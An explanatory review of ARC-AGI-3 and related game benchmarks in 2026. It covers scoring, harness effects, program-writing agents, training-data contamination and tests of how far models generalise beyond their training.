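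### How the score works

The score for a level compares the player's actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who finished that level:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

If people needed 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the ratio is one half and the level score is 25%. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's printed formula squares the limit too, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

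Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. If it needed twice as many actions as people on those four levels, it scores 12%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so fast play early can't make up for unfinished levels. Official runs cut a level off after five times the human median number of actions, when finishing it would earn only about 4% of the level's credit.

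Only actions in the game count, not reasoning, running code or simulating moves. This favours an agent that thinks for a long time before each experiment.

A score of 100% is also well above what ordinary players score. OpenAI estimates from the recorded games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

### Where early models went wrong

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of the latter two models' replays to find out why they scored so low.

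Most often, the models identified what an action did but did not infer a rule for winning from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing the rules of those games. A slight visual resemblance was enough to give them a false theory of how the whole game worked, although earlier knowledge can also suggest good hypotheses.

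Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistake about the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It could win the level despite this error, but it treated the win as confirmation of the theory. The second level required the player to match and push shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

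Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory too soon. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but tended not to settle on it. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores on the semi-private games then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
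| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that kept its reasoning | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two scores, so the later entries may also come from harnesses that use each company's own memory features. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that the GPT-6.2 Astra entry does.

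Many smaller or cheaper models still can't play these games. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%.

### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% to the two official harness settings described earlier, which discarded the model's private reasoning and deleted its oldest messages.

Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again every turn.

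The deletions began once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold no more than about 42 screens. Early experiments and their results would eventually be deleted.

OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and used compaction, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

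Results for GPT-6 Astra give a hint. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, both in the standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
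| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra mostly did better with more reasoning in the standard harness, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter, perhaps because the model could work out a rule once and keep it.

With effort set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. The handling of long histories therefore probably matters a great deal on its own. Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With reasoning off, it may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

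### Which harness is the fairer test?

ARC Prize wanted every model to play through the same simple interface. The standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve a game and leaves it to decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and that a shared interface makes companies' models easier to compare.

The foundation also had reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such scores partly measure the ingenuity of the harness's builders.

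OpenAI replies that keeping the reasoning and using compaction are ordinary settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and that its models learned to work with them in training. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that are rare in actual use.

OpenAI has the better case on this point. The two settings contain no hints about the games, so the evidence against specially built harnesses doesn't apply to them. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. But the standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model keeps its own notes. Outsiders can also read everything it carries forward, while the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that only the company can see. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

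### Astra's notes and its use of actions

In games with moving mechanisms, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes. It recorded one plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. Here 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms, and the other numbers are their planned lengths, in order. Other notes recorded rules, the positions of controls, or what the player was carrying and which way it faced.

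An agent can act directly on notes like these, unlike the anecdotes that filled many agents' files in EBR-bench. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, before Astra, and had worked out equations for reflections. Nobody has tested whether the notation improves play or simply accompanies a better understanding of the game.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

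The comparison uses first attempts by both the people and Astra. The people had no scratch pad, while the Provider Adapter preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, so some of Astra's advantage may come from better memory rather than better experiments.

### Writing the rules as a program

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, to model the guards' patrols and to compare its predictions with what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes this the agent's normal way of working:

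1. The model writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts the next screen for any action.
2. The harness replays all the actions so far through the program and lists every wrong prediction. The model revises the program until it fits the whole history.
3. The model chooses a target, and a search algorithm looks for a way to reach it inside the program. The target can be a win, or a position in which the model could test something it doesn't understand.
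4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If a screen differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

Lehrach and colleagues also had a model write a game as a program, but they gave it the rules, whereas Schema has to infer them. Schema also keeps testing the program in the situations it reaches in play, which makes it less likely that a program will pass every test on random games and then fail in serious play.

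Zeng and colleagues ran Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with Claude Code or Codex, ordinary coding harnesses in which the same models could also take notes and run programs:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

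These models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official harness, which has no such tools. At maximum effort, Sol scored 49 points higher with an ordinary coding harness, and another 34 points higher with Schema.

These figures are cleaner than those from Schema's first release in July because the later paper scores each configuration separately. In that release, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

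To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten longest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check during play | 52.4% |

Ten games are too few to rank the parts with confidence, but the replays show how the checks help. In one level, the player must refuel at stations that work only once. Without the check during play, the agent assumed it could reuse them. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

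Schema also worked outside ARC-AGI-3. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it won 19 of the 21 public games in *DiG-bench* and lost 34 lives, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost in the basic harness. At maximum effort, the difference shrank to 21 wins against 19. For the strongest models, the program may partly replace reasoning they could do without it at greater length.

Programs may have a larger advantage in very long episodes. MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had found 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. Early in the run, it learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it met a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-action route that worked exactly as predicted. At 20,000 actions, its program had about 2,000 lines, while the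 version that wrote prose had more than 6,000 lines of notes.

### An agent that writes its own manual

A program can fit everything the agent has seen and still contain the wrong rule. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall so far has been in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit the record, but only one will hold when a wall appears somewhere else.

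Their agent therefore writes a rulebook in ordinary language before it writes code. The rulebook states what the agent believes about the objects, controls and goal, and leaves open what the agent doesn't know. The model then turns the rulebook into a program. When one of the program's predictions fails, the model decides whether the rule was wrong or the code failed to express it, and corrects whichever is at fault. The agent accepts a new version only if the model judges the code faithful to the rulebook and the program reproduces every cell of every recorded screen.

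In one game, the agent went through eleven versions of the rulebook. The first, written before the agent had acted, listed two possible explanations for how some symbols were rotated. Later versions settled the question, and one reversed an earlier rule about the cursor. Older versions stay available, so the agent can check which ideas it has already tried.

Using Claude Opus 5, Memento 3 scored 100% on the public games with 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total. Opus 5 scored about 41% on the same games in the standard harness. NVIDIA (2026) also reports 100% for Opus 5 with its AVO agent system, compared with a baseline of 30%. That baseline matches the model's score on the harder semi-private games, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much AVO added.

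The written rulebook made fairly little difference. On three games, agents with and without it all scored 100%. Agents with the rulebook needed 617 actions in total, compared with 677 for agents that wrote only code. Each version played each game once, so chance could account for some of this difference.

Keeping two rival theories may help more, because an agent with a single wrong theory can follow plans that never expose the mistake. Zhao and colleagues ran one long game with two rulebooks and programs that shared a history and took turns supplying the plan. The agent finished in 597 actions instead of 899, though this too was a single comparison.

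They also had the agent learn the Atari game Pong. After 9,504 frames of play, it had written a controller that won 21–0 in three test games without further help from the language model. Earlier systems that also learned a model of the game used about 400,000 frames. But Pong is famous, so the language model had surely learned the basic rules in training and had less to discover than those systems did.

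Perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games also call for some caution because developers can study these games while building their harnesses. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. The comparisons between versions of Schema are more informative because every version played the same games.

The competition's private games test the same approach more strictly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It ran offline on one graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%.

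### Inferring a rule from other players' records

An agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 badly may have run poor experiments or drawn poor conclusions from good ones. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) rules out the first explanation by giving the agent records of earlier adventures instead of having it experiment. The records contain enough evidence to identify a hidden rule, which the agent must then apply to a new case.

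In one task, a warrior must buy the right weapon to defeat a castle's guardian. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and its role determines the colour. Suppose the agent has records of a large red weapon defeating a ranger-prophet, a short red one defeating a captain-prophet and a large grey one defeating a ranger-berserker. The agent can infer that a captain-berserker requires a short grey weapon, although it has no record of that guardian.

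Three other tasks use different kinds of rule. Both traits may add to the weapon's size, one trait may decide what the other controls, or one role may override everything else. Four more tasks apply the same patterns to procedures, so the agent has to work out which extra step to perform, how often, and whether to do it before or after buying the weapon. The records also include irrelevant adventures with no pattern.

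An agent could succeed without understanding the rule by trying every option. The main score therefore multiplies the success rate by the average efficiency of the successful attempts:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try everything, and t is the number the agent used. If n is 9, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the third scores 0.25, and success on the ninth scores 0. In a separate test, the model has to state the rule in words.

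Zheng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and seven people. On average, people scored 13% higher than the strongest model on the main measure and 30% higher on stating the rule. The models were better at choosing weapons than at working out procedures, while people did about equally well at both. These models are much weaker than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and the human group was small.

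The researchers then varied how much evidence two of the models received. On several tasks, scores rose until the records were just sufficient to identify the rule, and doubling the records did not raise them further, as would be expected if the models were inferring the rule. But on the task in which one trait decides what the other controls, the models did best with incomplete evidence. When the records contain fewer weapons, a model that copies one of them is more likely to pick the right one, and the scores closely followed that probability.

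GPT-5.4 mini also had trouble acting on the answers it found. When it only had to name the right weapon or procedure, it scored about 10 points higher on the weapon tasks and 27 points higher on the procedural ones than when it had to act the answer out. Acting should have produced higher scores, since it allowed partial credit for a later attempt. Even a manual that stated the hidden rule outright would therefore have solved only part of this model's problem.

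## How far the adaptation reaches beyond training

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games without instructions. How well this predicts its play in other unfamiliar games depends on how closely the test games resembled those in its training. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to judge the resemblance indirectly. They have five main ways of doing so:

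| Test | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private games | The model memorised the game or its solution | Training may have covered many similar games |
| Obscure games | The model read much advice on how to play well | It may know similar games |
| Games released after the training cutoff, the date of the model's latest training data | The model read about the game | An older game may have taught it most of what it needs |
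| Familiar games with altered rules | Habit alone explains a success | A failure may only mean that the altered game is harder |
| Renamed objects and actions | Familiar names gave the answer away | The model may still recognise the game's structure |

### Recognising a secret test by its format

The clearest evidence that training can help with a private test comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. They consist of puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours but ARC Prize sends to models as digits.

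The prompt that ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both are the colours ARC uses for those digits. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not which digit each stood for would guess both correctly about once in 90 tries. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model's training included a good deal of ARC material, enough for it to recognise the puzzles from the layout of the numbers.

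Gemini could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, so this doesn't show that it had seen the private ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that such familiarity helps models solve ARC puzzles, but they can't measure by how much or tell whether the training targeted ARC deliberately.

A company could prepare a model for private puzzles without ever seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this:

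1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, each will be similar to many that the model has trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. The same method should work for games, since games show whether the player has won.

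### Games designed to be different

The foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones so that this kind of preparation would be less useful. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The designers also gave each game a four-character code and kept its informal name secret, because a name could hint at the goal.

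The test for whether two games were too similar compared programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games were probably too similar.

Taken literally, this test is lenient. If each game needs a solution of at least 100 lines, a pair fails only when a single 100-line program solves both, which is possible only if the games share almost everything. The test also compares the games with one another, not with a model's training data, so it can't show that a game is new to the model.

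Scores on the public and semi-private games don't establish how far the adaptation reaches beyond training either. Claude Opus 5 did worse on the semi-private games, but they are also harder. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the semi-private games is more informative, because it could not have achieved that by memorising the public games alone.

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leakage, because companies' servers receive them during testing. The fully private games avoid this risk, and the best competition agents, which ran offline on open models, scored over 70% on them.

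Private tests also become less private as their authors write about them. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger derekjames describes a ten-room adventure game he wrote to test language models. The player must find three keys, and the hardest puzzle involves a room that rotates when someone turns a crank next door. By the time Claude Opus 5 solved the game, he had been publishing articles about it for months, starting in April 2026, and a later model's training data could have included them.

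### An obscure game and a recent sequel

Earthborne Rangers is obscure enough that the internet "broadly lacks useful information" on playing the benchmark's version well. A model may still have learned useful habits from other card games.

In July 2026, Epoch AI took the lack of improvement with practice as evidence that models remain fairly limited by their training distributions. It thought that focused training could probably raise scores on such games and that companies had not made this a priority. It also acknowledged that the limits of those distributions are becoming harder to see as companies spend billions of dollars on data.

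Frontier models have since overtaken the median human participant, and some now improve with practice. The July finding no longer holds, though its explanation may still be correct. Companies may have trained the models on similar games, or the models may have become better at learning unfamiliar ones.

Slay the Spire and its sequel allow a comparison between an old game and a new one. The player fights turn-based battles by drawing cards and spending limited energy to play them. Between battles, the player chooses a path on a branching map and adds cards to the deck. A player who loses starts again from the beginning. The original came out almost a decade ago, so models have learned a lot about it in training. The sequel came out in March 2026 and keeps the same core loop, according to *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of a Friday night experiment that used $100 of Claude credits.

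Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark tests models on both games. The models have to operate the game on a screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the results:

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra's win rate | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% | – |
| Original, hardest difficulty | 17% | 85% |
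| Sequel, hardest difficulty | 35% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Astra at the original's hardest difficulty, with 20%. The other models won almost no games at that level.

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's higher win rate there doesn't mean that it played better. The human results allow a rough correction. Top players go from about 5.7 wins per loss in the original to 19 in the sequel, a 3.4-fold increase, while Astra goes from 0.20 to 0.54, a 2.6-fold increase. If Astra depended heavily on memorised knowledge of the original, its results should have improved much less than people's. They improved a little less, and these estimates are too rough to show whether the difference is real. The comparison also assumes that people lost none of their own advantage in moving to a newer game.

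Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original probably don't come from prior knowledge alone. But the sequel is a weak test of adapting to a completely new game. A player who understands the original already knows how to build a deck, when to avoid a fight and how to read the map. The sequel had been on sale for about six months when OpenAI released Astra, so some guides to it may have been in the training data. Testing a model soon after a game's release, as in the Friday night experiment, makes it less likely that the model trained on guides to the game, but doesn't prevent it from using knowledge of earlier, similar games.

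In about six months, the best models went from struggling to win the original at all to winning more than 90% of games at base difficulty. Players had already been writing about the game for years, so the gain probably didn't come from new advice on the internet. It could have come from better planning, better control of the screen or practice on similar games.

### Changing the rules or the names

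Altering a familiar task is a more direct way to separate reasoning from habit. Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with eleven kinds of task, each in a normal version and a version with one changed assumption. For example, the model had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or decide whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

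GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9. Its judgements of chess openings also became much less accurate after the swap. Models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they weren't merely reciting, but their skill depended heavily on the usual conditions.

To check that a model had understood the change, the researchers asked simple questions about it, such as which number comes next in the new base. Correct answers make it less likely that the model's errors on the main task come from misunderstanding the change, but those errors still may not show that it lacks the underlying skill. Most people understand addition but would add more slowly and less accurately in base 9. A fair test therefore has to measure how much the change affects people too.

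These results come from older models. The closest successor with current models is *ICLWorld*, where Claude Opus 5.5 completed far more of the computer tasks than it could have by following a fixed habit. But the rules there concern things like letter case, where a model has little reason to prefer one version. Overriding a rule that thousands of games have reinforced may be harder, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes in the trading game suggest.

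When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the familiar words in games but kept the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate but could still do much of the task. In Messenger, tests with new combinations of objects and roles showed that one network had memorised the combinations it saw in training.

Neither kind of change fully hides a game. Chess with invented piece names still has an eight-by-eight board and two opposing sides. Gemini 3 recognised ARC puzzles from arrays of digits alone, so a model may also recognise a renamed game from its structure.

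### Small networks outside their training

A weakness of all these tests is that nobody outside the company knows what the model trained on. Small networks avoid this problem because researchers can choose all their training data. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) used small networks in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*.

They trained transformers on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence contained inputs and outputs of an unknown function f:

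x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ

The network had to predict f(xₖ). Each function came from a family, such as linear functions or sine waves, and some networks trained on a mixture of two families. The context did not name the family, so the network had to identify both the family and the particular function from the examples, with its weights fixed.

Within the families, this worked very well. A network trained on a mixture could tell from a few examples which family it faced, then predict almost as accurately as a network trained on that family alone. The researchers then tested functions that combined two families:

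f(x) = a · linear(x) + (1 − a) · sine(x)

When *a* is close to 0 or 1, the function belongs almost entirely to one family, and the network predicted it well. At intermediate values of *a*, its predictions were poor, although it had learned to handle each family separately. It also predicted poorly on sine waves with much higher or lower frequencies than those in its training.

In Bayesian terms, the network behaved as if combined functions had a prior probability of zero. It could select among the kinds of function it had learned but could not construct a new kind. The models that played ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 made a similar mistake when they treated unfamiliar games as Tetris or Frogger.

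This limit may well not apply to large models in the same form. The small networks had to give each answer immediately, while a large model can reason in stages. It could estimate the linear part, subtract it and identify a wave-like pattern in the remainder, or write a program to fit both parts. Its training text also contains descriptions of how to combine ideas. Some of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested could combine endings in an invented language, although others copied the nearest example.

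Although the networks were small, the experiment still matters because it shows that a model can learn almost perfectly from context and yet fail just outside its training distribution. A large model could have the same kind of limit much farther from its training data, where tests made of familiar components would not reach.

### Two explanations for the gains of 2026

One explanation for the recent gains is that companies now train models on so many games and other interactive tasks that a new game is usually similar to some of them. The other is that models have acquired a general ability to learn from context, perhaps by practising on many games, and can now use it on games unlike any of those.

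The ARC colour codes are the best direct evidence for coverage, because they show that a model can already know the format of a supposedly new test. Battleday and colleagues suspect something similar about their own private games. The experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues adds a mechanism, since their networks seemed flexible only while the test stayed within families they had seen in training.

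Results on other work also fit this explanation. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would receive. According to Mantell and Stewart, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. Astra roughly tied for first place. To find the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games so efficiently, a model has to choose informative experiments, but this ability doesn't seem to carry over fully to research. But research is much more complicated than a grid game, so the comparison can't rule out a general skill that works only on simpler problems.

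The best evidence for a general skill is Astra's play on the semi-private games. It usually needed fewer actions than people did, and it invented a notation suited to each game's mechanics. The content of its notes had to come from the game it was playing, although practice on similar games might explain how it learned to take notes. Astra also did well with the invented rules of *Witness*, with the obscure Earthborne Rangers and with the sequel to Slay the Spire.

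Two training experiments also support this, because the researchers knew what they had added to the model. Reinforcement learning on hidden-rule puzzles made Qwen3.8-27B much better at using written rules for other puzzles. Similar training on translation helped a smaller Qwen model with five unrelated languages. Both models applied what they had learned to new material, but neither was tested outside the kind of task it was trained on.

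ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, considers Astra's notes a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But he says the key unanswered question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

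Simple memorisation can't explain the results on private games, but broader training coverage still can. A private game may have new rules but consist of movements, obstacles and goals that the model has practised thousands of times. Testing whether the model adapts beyond its training therefore requires games that lack those familiar components.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Such an experiment needs a model with known training data. Researchers could start with an open model such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text, and control all the games it practises on afterwards:

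1. Build several hundred games from 20 mechanics, such as mirrored movement, sliding on ice and keys that open only certain doors. Divide the mechanics into two groups of ten, A and B, and never mix the groups in one game.
2. Train one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on games from group A, and another copy on games from group B, for the same number of moves.
3. Test both copies on new games from both groups, without manuals.

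Every test game would then be close to one copy's training and far from the other's, which would remove the usual problem that unfamiliar games may also be harder.

Suppose the original model wins 10% of the test games, and each copy wins 60% of new games from its own group. If training mainly provides coverage, each copy should win only slightly more than 10% of the games from the other group. If training teaches a general skill, it should win close to 60% of them. A result of 35% would suggest that both effects matter. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with more mechanics to see whether the gap between the two groups closes.

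The result might not hold for much larger models. OLMo 2's training text surely covers ice and keys, so the result also wouldn't show how a model handles mechanics that its training text never described. Researchers could reduce this second problem by searching the published training text for each mechanic and including some that they can't find there.

Closed models require a less direct test. Game designers could write pairs of new games that look identical but have opposite rules, with one game following the conventions of most games and the other reversing them. Both people and the model would play each version. If people's win rate is 10 percentage points lower on the reversed version and the model's is 40 points lower, the model's larger drop suggests that it depends on familiar rules. If both drop by about 10 points, the model adapts about as well as people do, at least to this kind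 of change.

### Skills that appear after release

The same ability makes models harder to test for dangerous capabilities because, as Epoch AI points out, a model that can learn unfamiliar tasks could gain such a capability after its release. A test normally measures what the model can do with the material and time the testers provide, but users can later supply a better manual, more demonstrations or months of accumulated notes without changing the weights.

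Earthborne Rangers gives a harmless example. A tester who stopped after two playthroughs would have underestimated what Claude Opus 5.5 could do after ten.

Testers can partly correct for this by letting a model practise before they test it. They can also give it an expert's guide, which may bring out abilities that would otherwise take many attempts to develop. But long practice is expensive, and a guide helps only with tasks the testers have thought of, and only if the expert knows the strategies a model might eventually discover.

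Which explanation is right affects how testers should work. If models mainly depend on coverage, a company can use its training data to predict where new skills are likely to appear and concentrate its tests there. If models have a general skill of learning from context, the training data is a much poorer guide, and testers would also have to measure how quickly a model learns, including on tasks nobody prepared it for.
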